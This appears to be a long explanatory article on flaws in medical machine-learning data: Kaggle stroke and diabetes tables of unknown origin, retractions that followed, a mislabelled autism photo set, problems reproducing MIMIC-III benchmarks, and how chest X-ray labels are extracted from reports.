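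Some of this could have an innocent explanation. A curator might have deleted every patient with a missing value, or filled in the gaps, without telling anyone, and someone might have rounded the blood results. But rounding to 18 levels would leave most of a strong correlation intact, so the weak link between the two glucose measures is harder to explain. Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify the authenticity of either dataset and that nobody should use them to inform research or practice, though they stop short of calling the data fabricated.

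### How duplicates inflate a score

If a table contains duplicate records and a researcher splits the rows at random, one copy can land in the training set and the other in the test set. Because of this leakage, a model can predict the test copy correctly by memorising the answer. Suppose a test set has 20 records, 10 of which also appear in the training set. Model A memorises its training records, and model B learns a simpler rule that works the same way for patients in the training set and new patients.

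| Model | Correct on 10 new patients | Correct on 10 copied records | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (memorises) | 7 | 10 | 17/20 = 85% |
| B (simple rule) | 8 | 8 | 16/20 = 80% |

Model A wins the benchmark, although model B is better on new patients, the only ones for whom a clinic needs a prediction.

More generally, a model that is right on a share *a* of new patients and remembers its training set perfectly scores *a* + *d*(1 − *a*), where *d* is the share of test records with copies in the training set. For model A, that is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. A few thousand duplicates in a table of 100,000 would have a much smaller effect. With *d* at 0.05, the score rises only from 70% to 71.5%. That could still change the order of two closely matched models, but the duplicates are probably more important as a sign that something went wrong in making the table.

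Deleting identical rows solves the problem only if each patient has one row. In scan datasets, a patient may have several different images. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs*, a trial of a Google tool on public X-rays, acknowledges that X-rays of the same person may have been in both the training and test sets, because the dataset's documentation had no patient identifiers. Removing duplicate files would not have ruled this out.

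### How reuse gave the data authority

Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built prediction models on these two datasets. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that the studies came from researchers in 32 countries, and that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Eleven models became computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when Gibson and colleagues published their findings. One model appears in a medical device patent.

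The study found evidence that three models had reached clinical practice, and Retraction Watch describes three cases that seem to be the same ones. One team wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third that it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. These claims all come from the researchers' own papers, so they may overstate the models' effect on care.

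When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, one researcher defended his use of the dataset by citing 25 other articles that had used it. He wrote that its presence in the literature showed it was "a commonly accepted resource". But those articles are evidence of where the data came from only if at least one of the teams had checked. *Scientific Reports* retracted his paper in April 2026 because the authors could not provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy.

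Review articles make the weakness harder to see. Eighty-six reviews cited models built on the two datasets, which Barnett compares to laundering because very few readers of a review check the original data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* (2024), for example, covers ten articles that used data from Kaggle, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. The ten may not all have used the disputed table, but a reader comparing their accuracy figures would have no reason to check. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) is more careful and records which studies shared a dataset, so that ten papers on one file would not count as ten independent replications.

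Even criticism of the stroke dataset has been cited to support its use. A July 2026 preprint justified using the dataset on the grounds that it was "widely adopted". The preprint said that more than 100 research articles had used it, and its source for that figure was Barnett's work warning against the dataset.

### Retractions, and Kaggle's defence

Journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles by 10 July 2026, according to QUT. Barnett and Gibson wanted an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, on every article they had identified. They also wanted every online tool removed until someone could confirm where the data came from. Springer Nature, which had published 11 of the articles, said it would act case by case. Elsevier, which had published nine, promised to investigate, and MDPI, which had published 11, said its investigation was under way.

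A Kaggle spokesperson said that the site relies on its users to report provenance, that the two datasets do not break its terms of service, and that synthetic data are legitimate there. The spokesperson added that such datasets are "intended for benchmarking and development", not for use as primary evidence in medical research. The stroke dataset was still online at the end of July.

This defence assumes that data of unknown origin is good enough for benchmarking, which seems wrong. Suppose someone made up a stroke table by giving each imaginary patient points for age, weight and smoking, then labelling everyone above a certain total as a stroke case. Logistic regression, which also adds up weighted inputs, would do extremely well on this table, and a neural network would have no further pattern to learn. The ranking of the models would reflect the formula and might not hold for real patients.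 A table like this is fine for teaching. It is also fine for testing whether a method can recover a formula that the researchers have published, but nobody has published one for the Kaggle tables.

*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* (2026) at least discloses that its authors could not confirm whether their 1,000 records came from real patients, and it treats the data only as a methodological benchmark. Readers can then avoid drawing clinical conclusions, but they still can't tell whether the best model on these records would be the best on patients.

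Researchers trained a stroke detector on a third Kaggle dataset, which supposedly contained 1,024 images of different patients with drooping faces. The images included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, several other film stars, and many people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not caused by a stroke. Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but it stayed online. He then traced four of the photographs to a paper in a Canadian dental journal, and Kaggle removed the dataset after the journal complained about copyright. The old page now shows an error with no explanation. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper on the stroke detector in June 2026, but Retraction Watch found at least two other papers published that year that used the same images.

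### Photographs of children labelled autistic

A dataset can also fail even when its creator has stated where it came from. In 2019, Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, uploaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces to Kaggle, half of them labelled autistic and half not. He wrote that he had downloaded photographs from "websites devoted to the subject of autism". Dorothy Bishop, a neuropsychologist at Oxford, pointed out in The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* that nobody could confirm the labels without knowing who the children were. Their families had probably not agreed to the research. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, the comparison photographs came from across the internet, so a model could have separated the two groups by how different websites choose and crop their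 pictures.

Kaggle removed the dataset in 2022 for violating its terms. Piosenka put the files on Google Drive. Two other users had apparent copies on Kaggle, which disappeared only after The Transmitter asked Google about them in 2025. By then at least 90 publications had cited some version of the data.

Springer Nature came across the dataset in late 2025, through separate investigations of two papers. It searched all its publications, found 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters that had used a version of the dataset, and decided to retract them all. It also planned to remove the text of all but one, leaving only the retraction notice and details such as the title and authors. The following March, Medical Brief reported that nearly all the retractions were complete and that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had placed expressions of concern on 25 articles.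 Elsevier, PLOS and Wiley also acted, although several papers from other publishers remained available without a retraction.

Springer Nature also warned other publishers about the photographs, addressing the whole dataset instead of waiting for complaints about individual papers. A similar search for papers that used the stroke and diabetes datasets should be fairly easy, since Gibson and colleagues have already found 125.

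### How copying strips a dataset of its documentation

Even a well-documented dataset can lose its provenance when people copy it. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues studied this on Kaggle and Hugging Face in *Copycats* (2024). A medical imaging dataset typically starts with images, labels, patient identifiers, details such as age, sex and scanner, and a licence. Someone who wants to train a classifier needs only the images and labels, so they may upload only those. Anyone who then copies that version may find no record of the hospital, the patients or the conditions of use.

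The team's main example was a set of skin photographs from the ISIC archive, which researchers use to test melanoma detection. The original datasets total 38 gigabytes. In May 2024, Kaggle had 640 related datasets totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 62 times as much. Some had useful additions, such as outlines of the lesions, but several versions with around 13,000 downloads lacked the original source or the licence. The team also found 350 datasets related to one collection of brain tumour scans, and an upload titled "ACDC lung" that contained images of hearts. ACDC is a set of heart scans and ACDC-LungHP is a set of lung tissue images, so somebody had probably confused the two.

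Losing the patient identifiers makes the duplicate problem worse, because users can no longer keep all of a patient's images on the same side of the split. Six of the ten most cited medical datasets clearly gave identifiers in their original documentation. For the copies, users often have to download the whole dataset to find out whether it includes them.

Kaggle scores datasets for "usability", partly on how complete their documentation is, and uses the score to rank search results. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets with a score of 100%. A curator could get a high score while listing the update frequency as "never" or the provenance as something like "uses internet sources". The team doubted that a rating such as "86% complete" could reflect what users need from documentation. PhysioNet, a repository for medical data, has editors who check each submission and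 can return it if the expected metadata are missing.

### A known origin and a narrow population

Unlike the Kaggle diabetes table, the Pima diabetes dataset has a known source. Its 768 records describe Pima women, members of a Native American people in Arizona, and come from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases. This information can be kept when the data is copied. DataHub took the file for its *Diabetes Dataset* from Kaggle but still names the institute. The dataset's documentation also notes missing values, which are expected in data from real patients.

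Anyone who reads this can see that the data represent one sex and one community. Researchers have nevertheless used them as a general test of diabetes prediction since 1988, when the first such study reported 76% accuracy. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) cites a review which found that 71% of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained models on the Pima data. It also cites evidence that AUROC falls by 0.06 to 0.11 when models built on such specific groups are tested on other populations. Knowing the data's origin lets careful researchers limit their claims to women like these, but it evidently did not lead most of the field to look for other data.

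Kishore and Navaneethan responded by using far more records, 353,680. Of these, 253,680 came from a lifestyle survey, and the other 100,000 had complete glucose and HbA1c values. The Kaggle diabetes table also has 100,000 rows and includes both measurements. If these are the same records, their origin is unknown, unlike that of the small dataset they replaced.

### What a provenance requirement would have stopped

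Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require provenance reporting. This would probably have stopped most honest papers on the two Kaggle datasets, because the researchers could not have said where the data came from. Journals that retracted papers for lack of provenance in effect applied this requirement after publication. However, the rule would need to require a minimum standard of provenance. One team acknowledged that it had no provenance information and still made clinical recommendations, which a rule requiring only a statement would allow.

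A rule of this kind would not have kept out the Pima data, and it should not have. The autism photographs might also have passed, since Piosenka had said where he got them. Someone still had to read his answer and recognize that a picture's appearance on an autism website does not show that the person in it was diagnosed with autism.

Invented answers are harder to deal with. Several teams that used the stroke table named a source: two cited clinics in Bangladesh, one "prestigious healthcare organizations", one clinical volunteers, and one electronic records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Barnett thinks most of them were lying, because they gave different origins for the same data. Any of these answers would fill the box on a form, and an editor who saw only one of the papers would have no reason to doubt it. A mandatory question might even lead more authors to invent a source, because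 those who now omit it would have to write something.

False descriptions are easier to catch when a dataset has a known curator. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) describes finding three papers that tested lie-detection models on supposed recordings of brain activity. One of their two datasets was Wolsink's, and it contained no such recordings. Wolsink knew this and could say so publicly, and a decision to retract came three days after a comment on the published work. No curator has come forward to do the same for the stroke table.

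Felix Ritchie, who developed a framework for the safe use of data, proposes a register of validated datasets. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) sketches a version in which medical experts would collect the data, an outside body would certify them, and journals would ask for a certificate before considering a paper. Certification should catch data from an invented clinic, provided the certifier tries to contact the clinic. Validating so many datasets would be expensive, though. Kaggle hosts more than 550,000, and the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada employs full-time staff just to validate new data before adding them to its own database.

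## MIMIC-III: a documented database whose results were still hard to compare

Unlike the Kaggle tables, MIMIC-III has a known origin, the intensive-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) provides the data to researchers who take a course on human-subject research and sign a data use agreement. Its documentation contained answers to roughly 80% of the questions in the Healthsheet trial. Yet for years it was very hard to tell which of the many models trained on MIMIC-III was best, even at a common task like predicting death.

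Much of the difficulty in comparing results arises because the curators released a database rather than a benchmark. MIMIC-III contains measurements, prescriptions, laboratory results and clinical notes, but no task, label or data split, so each team has to define its own.

The versions also differ in their data sources and coverage. MIMIC-II, which covered 2001 to 2008, took admission times from the intensive-care units' own system, whereas MIMIC-III takes them from a hospital-wide administrative database. According to Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, the two times usually differ by no more than a few hours, but that is enough to move some patients across a cut-off such as 48 hours. MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, covers much more of the hospital. The version that Pollet and McDermott (2026) used in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological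 Progress in Health AI* has 364,627 people, of whom 65,366 (18%) had an intensive-care stay.

### Two teams predict death in hospital

Imagine two teams that both train a model on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. Team A follows the rules of Harutyunyan and colleagues' mortality task. It takes adults only, drops any hospital admission with more than one intensive-care stay, and keeps stays longer than 48 hours. Team B uses the rules in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), which keep each patient's first intensive-care stay if it lasted at least 36 hours. Here is what happens to five invented patients:

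| Patient | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dies after 40 hours | Left out (under 48 hours) | Death |
| 2. Leaves intensive care after three days, returns during the same admission and dies | Left out (two stays in one admission) | Death |
| 3. Stays four days and survives, then returns a year later, stays five days and dies | One survival and one death | Survival |
| 4. Stays three days and survives | Survival | Survival |
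| 5. Dies after 30 hours | Left out | Left out |

Team A has three stays and one death, and team B has four stays and two deaths. The only stays they share are two survivals, so the two models are trained on deaths from entirely different patients. Real cohorts overlap far more than this, but it is hard to tell how much from their sizes. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) applied team A's rules in *Peeking into a black box* and got 21,139 stays, while team B's rules gave 21,877.

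Neither set of rules is wrong. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* justifies a 48-hour minimum stay as a way to exclude patients who were in intensive care only because local protocol required monitoring after treatment. The minimum also excludes everyone who dies within that time, which matters if the model is meant to give early warning.

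The teams then choose a time window, the part of the stay that the model can use. Say team A uses the first 48 hours and team B the first 24. A longer window gives the model more information and brings it closer to the outcome. Johnson and colleagues used gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to test this on one group of patients. The AUROC was 0.906 with a 24-hour window, 0.923 with 48 hours and 0.931 with 72. If the cohort includes people who die before the window closes, some of that gain comes from recognising patients who are already dying. Johnson and Mark, in *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, set a different task by taking data from a random moment in each stay, and got 0.920.

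The next step is cleaning the data. *Beyond the Model* (Subedar, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports heart rates in MIMIC-III as high as 9,999,999 beats per minute. Removing values outside the range 1 to 600 discarded 507 of about 1.16 million entries and lowered the mean from 98.6 to 90, while the median stayed at 86. Few people would object to removing such values, but discarding every patient with at least 10% of hourly values missing is riskier, because gaps often mean that the patient was in surgery or having a scan. In the paper's data, this filter raised the average heart rate and blood pressure of patients who died and lowered those of survivors, which makes the two groups easier or harder to tell apart for reasons unrelated to the model. The paper describes the filter as improving mortality prediction in one passage and harming it in another, so it is better evidence that filtering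 affects the score than of whether it raises or lowers it.

Rules about missing data can also remove most of a cohort. *RGX Ensemble Model for Advanced Prediction of Mortality Outcomes in Stroke Patients* reduced its MIMIC-III cohort from 2,513 stroke patients to 590.

Finally, the teams split their data into training and test sets. Team A has to keep both of patient 3's stays in the same set to avoid leakage. Team B has only one stay per patient, so it doesn't have this problem. If team A reports an AUROC of 0.86 and team B reports 0.88, the difference could come from the patients, the window, the cleaning, the split or the model, and a reader who sees only the two papers can't tell which.

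### Rebuilding 38 published experiments

Johnson and colleagues tested how much of this a careful reader could reconstruct. All three had helped create MIMIC-III, so few people were better placed to do it. They collected 28 papers, containing 38 experiments, that predicted mortality from MIMIC data and reported an AUROC. They had already excluded two other papers because their selection rules were too complex to reproduce. For each experiment, they followed the published description to extract the patients, then compared the size of their cohort with the size reported in the paper.

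In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the original. The largest gap was 11,767 patients, between the 10,202 that one paper reported and the 21,969 that the team found. Only three of the 28 papers came with open code.

Some authors probably left out rules that seemed too obvious to state. Three papers that predicted death in the months after discharge reported death rates at least ten percentage points below those in the rebuilt cohorts, most likely because the researchers had excluded people who died in the hospital. Other descriptions were ambiguous. A "medical" intensive-care patient could be someone in the medical unit or someone under the medical team's care, and these are not always the same people. One of the closest matches, 10,696 patients against 10,066, was for a study whose first author had described the cohort in a doctoral thesis,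 where there was room to explain it.

The team also trained two simple models on each rebuilt cohort. Logistic regression did at least as well as the best published model in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting in 82%. The team warned that the mismatched cohorts confound the comparison, and their own figures support this. For Harutyunyan and colleagues' benchmark, gradient boosting scored 0.94 against a published 0.86. The rebuilt cohort had 45,493 stays, close to the 42,276 in the whole benchmark, but the benchmark's mortality task uses only stays longer than 48 hours, about half of that total. Johnson and colleagues, who built the database, list no such rule. They probably missed it and included patients who died within the first 48 hours, which would make the task much easier.

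Caballero Barajas and Akella had reported that their AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.74 as the window grew from 24 to 72 hours, but the models rebuilt for the same experiments improved with a longer window. The published comparison does not establish why the trend reversed.

### Twenty studies on one fixed set-up

Harutyunyan and colleagues had meant to solve this problem by publishing the split, the task definitions and the metrics along with the code. Three years later, Bellamy, Beam and Celi (2020) reported in *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data* that about 190 papers had cited the benchmark, but only 19 had trained models on exactly the same set-up. (Adibi and colleagues later found at most nine studies per benchmark, presumably because they counted differently.) Many of the others had changed the preprocessing, the split, the task or the excluded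 patients, so their results were no longer directly comparable.

With the original paper, that made 20 studies, which reported a total of 178 or 210 models (the review gives both figures). Bellamy and colleagues plotted the best result from each paper against its date and found no significant trend on any of the four tasks. Progress was far smaller than on ImageNet. For mortality, the average AUROC was 0.834 for logistic regression and 0.850 for the LSTM, a neural network that processes measurements in order, but the difference was not significant. Neural networks had a small but significant advantage in predicting imminent decline (0.898 against 0.870) and in identifying patients' conditions.

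"Little progress" is a fair summary of these results, though the test was not very sensitive. Only 13 papers attempted the mortality task over about three years, and some of them aimed to make models easier to interpret, not more accurate. The highest possible score is also unknown, and logistic regression may already have been near it. Nobody can use 48 hours of data to predict exactly who will die, partly because deaths in intensive care also depend on decisions by families and doctors that the measurements don't record.

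Bellamy and colleagues proposed reserving the word "benchmark" for a complete experimental set-up: a public dataset with a defined split, precisely defined tasks and metrics chosen in advance. By this standard, Harutyunyan and colleagues' version of MIMIC-III is a benchmark, but MIMIC-III itself is not. Even a set-up with published tasks can leave researchers too much choice. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* offered several versions of the mortality label and six sets of input features. About 80 papers had cited it, but few of them had results that overlapped.

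A fixed set-up does not replace documentation. The review gives the example of blood sugar, which staff can measure with a bedside device or in a laboratory. The two methods differ in accuracy, but a dataset may combine their results in one column. If every team uses that column, their scores are comparable but share a fault that only metadata about the measurement would reveal.

### Testing the benchmark model at Stanford

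A model can also do well on a fixed set-up and still have serious weaknesses that the metric doesn't show. Röösli and colleagues tested one of the benchmark's own mortality models, a variant of the LSTM, in three stages. They first reproduced its results on the Boston data. They then ran the same model on 6,407 intensive-care stays at Stanford between 2014 and 2019, selected by the same rules. Finally, they retrained it on Stanford patients and tested it on other Stanford patients. About 71% of the Boston patients were white, compared with 53% at Stanford.

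| | Boston model, Boston patients | Boston model, Stanford patients | Retrained model, Stanford patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| AUPRC | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Share of deaths flagged | 26% | 19% | 18% |

The AUROC looks respectable throughout, but the model flagged only about a quarter of the patients who died in Boston and fewer than a fifth at Stanford, partly because it flagged only patients whose predicted risk was at least 50%. A lower threshold would catch more deaths but raise more false alarms, and it would not fix the calibration. At Stanford, the Boston model predicted an average risk of 7.0%, but 10.2% of patients died.

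The model also ranked Black patients' risks less accurately than white patients' in all three stages, and the gap was widest after retraining. Its predictions were less accurate for patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes, than for privately insured patients in the first and third stages but not the second. The team found no consistent difference in ranking accuracy between men and women.

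The Stanford results for Black patients rest on only 354 stays, about 33 of which ended in death, and the test of the retrained model used only some of these. The Boston results point the same way and are firmer, because the full cohort includes 2,016 stays by Black patients. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* reached a more favourable conclusion about the fairness of its own mortality models, but found bias in which treatments patients received. Röösli and colleagues note that several dozen teams had already used the benchmark to compare new methods without reporting any check of this kind.

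### Writing the task as code

Since written descriptions of cohorts had failed so often, the obvious remedy was to share code. Johnson, Stone and colleagues (2017) introduced *The MIMIC Code Repository*, a public collection of scripts for studies on MIMIC. Such a script selects the same patients every time, but someone with a different database has to rewrite it.

Xu, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *ACES*, separate the part of a task that depends on the database from the part that doesn't. A short file first says which codes in a particular database mean "admission", "discharge" and "death". The rest of the file defines the task in those terms, and a program then finds the patients. Their example, which predicts death in hospital, works like this:

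1. Every hospital admission starts a possible case.
2. The model may use everything in the patient's record up to 24 hours after admission, and this must include at least five events.
3. The patient must still be in the hospital, and alive, 48 hours after admission.
4. The label is whichever comes next, discharge or death.

Authors used to leave rules like the third out of their papers. Here the program applies only the rules in the file, so a forgotten rule has no effect on the cohort, and anyone who reads the file can see what the authors did. The choice of starting event greatly affects the size of the cohort. In one portion of MIMIC-IV with 47,954 patients, a 24-hour mortality task included 20,971 of them when it started from hospital admission and 4,768 when it started from admission to intensive care.

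Another hospital can use the task by changing only the first part of the file. Someone there still has to decide which code means "death", and if that hospital sends dying patients to a hospice, the file will reproduce the error. Xu and colleagues promise the exact same cohort only on the same public dataset, but the task is the same in concept on other data.

These files are easiest to use with data in a common format. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) turns a patient's record into a list of events, each with a time and a code. *A Collection of Innovations in Medical AI for patient records in 2024* (2025) describes it as a "lightweight schema", and also covers MEDS-DEV, a benchmark in which researchers run shared models on many datasets. A hospital can take part without releasing any records because it runs the task and training recipe on its own data. *MEDS-Tab* (2024) adds a tool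 for producing strong, simple models in this format, which makes it easier to compare a new method with a strong baseline.

A shared framework also lets researchers measure how much these choices matter. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (Van de Water, 2024) used one to vary the dataset, cohort and preprocessing, and found that these often affected performance more than the type of model did. Results from outside the framework remain hard to compare with those inside it. The models in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025), which used the same framework, scored lower on mortality prediction than those in similar work. The paper points to differences in preprocessing and cohorts, but also says it did not try the usual ways of improving scores for rare outcomes. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review, still lists vaguely defined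 cohorts and unpublished preprocessing scripts among the main obstacles to reproducing MIMIC studies.

### Ten years of algorithms, run again

Pollet and McDermott used these tools to make the kind of comparison that the earlier literature couldn't support. They had AI coding agents rewrite 12 algorithms, dating from 2016 to 2025, to work with MEDS data. They trained each one from scratch on MIMIC-IV and on NWICU, an intensive-care database from Northwestern with 25,923 patients. Experts designed ten tasks for each database, such as predicting kidney injury, and a computer generated ten more by picking an event and a time limit at random. One of the random tasks was to predict whether staff would remove a certain size of intravenous catheter within two days.

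Gradient boosting, which was available for almost the whole period, was the best algorithm in all four settings, but its input had changed. The best version, from 2024, summarised every code in MIMIC-IV over many time periods, which produced almost six million features. It averaged an AUROC of 0.860 on the expert-designed MIMIC-IV tasks. A 2017 version, with a small set of features chosen for their clinical relevance, scored 0.805, still ahead of several newer neural networks. Little of the progress came from newer model designs.

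The rankings were also surprisingly consistent across the four settings. Of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve algorithms, 76% to 92% came out in the same order in any two settings. The random tasks on MIMIC-IV gave the same order as the expert-designed ones for 91% of pairs. This suggests that for ranking algorithms, it matters more that everyone does the same task than that the task is clinically useful. That would somewhat weaken the case for choosing benchmarks by the quality of their labels, although two American databases and ten tasks per setting are a small basis for generalising. Individual expert-designed tasks reversed the overall order of a pair about 16% of the time, so a hospital interested only in kidney injury should look at the results for kidney injury.

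The winners' results warrant caution. McDermott helped develop both the system that came first and the one that came second in three of the four settings. Each algorithm got its own coding agent and the same checks, which should limit favouritism, but nobody consulted the original authors. One algorithm did barely better than chance on most tasks, perhaps because, by design, it mainly uses diagnoses and ignores the frequent measurements that short-term predictions depend on.

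### Comparison and approval

Some researchers think this effort goes into the wrong kind of test. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) argues that patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time, so a model's good results in one place can't show that it will work in another. Youssef and colleagues (2023) conclude that hospitals should test a model on their own patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards.

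The Stanford study supports them. Staff there recorded height in about 90% of stays, compared with 19% in Boston, and recorded blood pressure in an average of 20 of the first 48 hours, compared with 43 in Boston. A model trained in Boston has learned recording habits that differ elsewhere, and no Boston benchmark would have revealed that it underestimated risk at Stanford. Repeated testing can also detect changes over time within one hospital, which MIMIC-III users can hardly study because the public version hides the year of admission.

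The usual reply is that benchmarks are for comparing methods, not for approving models. Bellamy and colleagues cite an argument that a benchmark in this field can promote better methods or better implementation, but not both. The evidence fits this division fairly well, because methods transfer between hospitals better than trained models do. The Boston model lost accuracy at Stanford, but the same design, retrained on Stanford patients, did about as well there as it had in Boston. Pollet and McDermott found that the ranking of the algorithms mostly held between hospitals when they trained each one from scratch.

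Hospitals need this kind of comparison because most have too few patients to make it themselves. Even at Stanford, the 95% confidence interval for the retrained model's AUROC ran from 0.839 to 0.904, wider than the gap between the best and third-best algorithms in Pollet and McDermott's trial on MIMIC-IV. A smaller hospital could check whether one model was safe to use but would struggle to choose the best of 12.

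The reply is weaker on fairness. Retraining at Stanford did not improve predictions for Black patients relative to others, so the fault may lie partly in the training method, or in records that both hospitals keep in similar ways. A benchmark that ranks methods by a single average would hide this disparity, and every hospital that adopted the top-ranked method could reproduce it.

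## Chest X-ray collections: wrong labels and hidden shortcuts

MIMIC-III came without labels, and each team had to make its own. The large public collections of chest X-rays come with labels, which ought to make results easier to compare. But for the great majority of the images, nobody looked at the X-ray to produce the label. Software extracted it from the report that a radiologist had already written for the patient's doctors. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe such collections as the basis of much current research. Three of them are:

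| Collection | Images | Source | Part of the report the software searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | Findings and impression |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Stanford Hospital, California | Impression |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | Impression, findings or final section |

The findings section describes the image in detail, and the impression sums up what matters.

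### How software turns a report into a label

ChestX-ray14 grew out of a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset with eight disease labels. In *ChestX-ray8* (2017), Wang, Peng and colleagues explain that they could not pay online workers to label the images, as the makers of photograph collections do, because reading an X-ray takes medical training. Instead, two programs searched each radiologist's report for disease names, and the team pooled the results to miss as few as possible. Hand-written grammatical rules then removed any mention of a disease that the radiologist had ruled out or only suspected. From the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", the rules remove all three conditions, while a simpler text search might remove only the first. (Pneumothorax is air around the lung, and pleural effusion is fluid around it.) A disease that the radiologist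 only suspected therefore gets the same label as one that is absent.

Nobody had labelled the NIH reports by hand, so the team checked its method on 2,435 reports from a smaller collection, OpenI, that people had already annotated. Of the labels the software assigned, 90% were right (precision), and it found 91% of the labels it should have (recall). Recall was this high partly because more than half of the reports were normal, and the software recognised nearly all of those. For the eight diseases alone, recall works out at about 80%. About a third of the pneumonia labels were wrong, and the software found only six of the 15 masses.

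Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, wrote a new labeller for the Stanford reports. It covers 14 observations, including 12 kinds of abnormality, and works in three steps:

1. It searches the impression for phrases that radiologists had listed for each observation.
2. It checks each mention against rules for uncertainty, then negation, then uncertainty again. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain, but without the first check the rule for "exclude" would make it negative. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
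3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and otherwise it is negative. If the report never mentions the observation, the label stays blank.

The software counts unmatched mentions as positive, so unexpected wording can produce false positives. Rafferty and Rajan quote a MIMIC-CXR report that the software labelled as pneumonia, although it ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The "no" grammatically modifies "consolidation", so presumably none of the negation rules applied to "pneumonia".

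Two radiologists labelled 1,000 Stanford reports to test the software. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.95 for spotting mentions, 0.90 for negation and 0.77 for uncertainty. The software beat the NIH method on every finding that Irvin and colleagues compared, but the test reports came from the hospital for which they had written their rules. The radiologists saw only the text, so the test measures how well the software reads reports but not whether the reports match the images.

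Johnson, Pollard and colleagues released the Boston images with the same kind of labels in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019). According to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), these labels came from the CheXpert labeller and NegBio. NegBio also produced the NIH labels, according to *CheXbert* (2020). Anyone who uses MIMIC-CXR therefore depends on rules that other teams wrote for other hospitals' reports.

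Errors also enter before and after the software runs. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) point out in *Machine learning for medical imaging* that a report on a follow-up scan may omit a finding everyone already knows about, so the patient is labeled negative for it. A label usually applies to a whole examination, so a front view can carry the label for something visible only from the side.

The user then has to decide how to treat "uncertain" labels. The CheXpert training set has 4,576 examinations with a positive pneumonia label and 15,658 with an uncertain one, so counting uncertain as positive makes pneumonia 4.4 times as common. Irvin and colleagues tried five approaches and found that none was best overall. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), counting uncertain as positive gave an AUROC of 0.858, and counting it as negative gave 0.811. For consolidation, in which fluid or other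 material fills part of the lung, counting uncertain as positive gave a lower AUROC (0.899) than counting it as negative (0.932). These differences are within the margin of error, since the validation set had 200 examinations. Still, because the approach is left to the user, two teams that both report training on CheXpert may have used quite different labels.

### Two radiologists check the labels

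Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check whether they agreed with the labels on 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. Each set had 20 images for each of six labels. Each cell gives the first radiologist's rate of agreement, then the second's.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
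| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Overall agreement was between 49% and 59%. The sample gives rare, error-prone labels the same weight as common ones, so this result does not mean that about half of all the labels are false. Weighting each label by its frequency in the data that Rafferty and Rajan prepared for their other experiments raises agreement to roughly 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR and 55% and 57% for CheXpert. These figures still leave out most negative labels, such as "no pneumothorax" on an image with an enlarged heart, and many of those are easy to get right.

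The figures for lung cancer also understate the software's accuracy. The CheXpert labeller has no lung cancer category, only "lung lesion", which Rafferty and Rajan renamed "lung cancer" on a radiologist's advice. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about lesions that are real but not cancerous, although the radiologists saw nothing abnormal in 18 of the disputed images.

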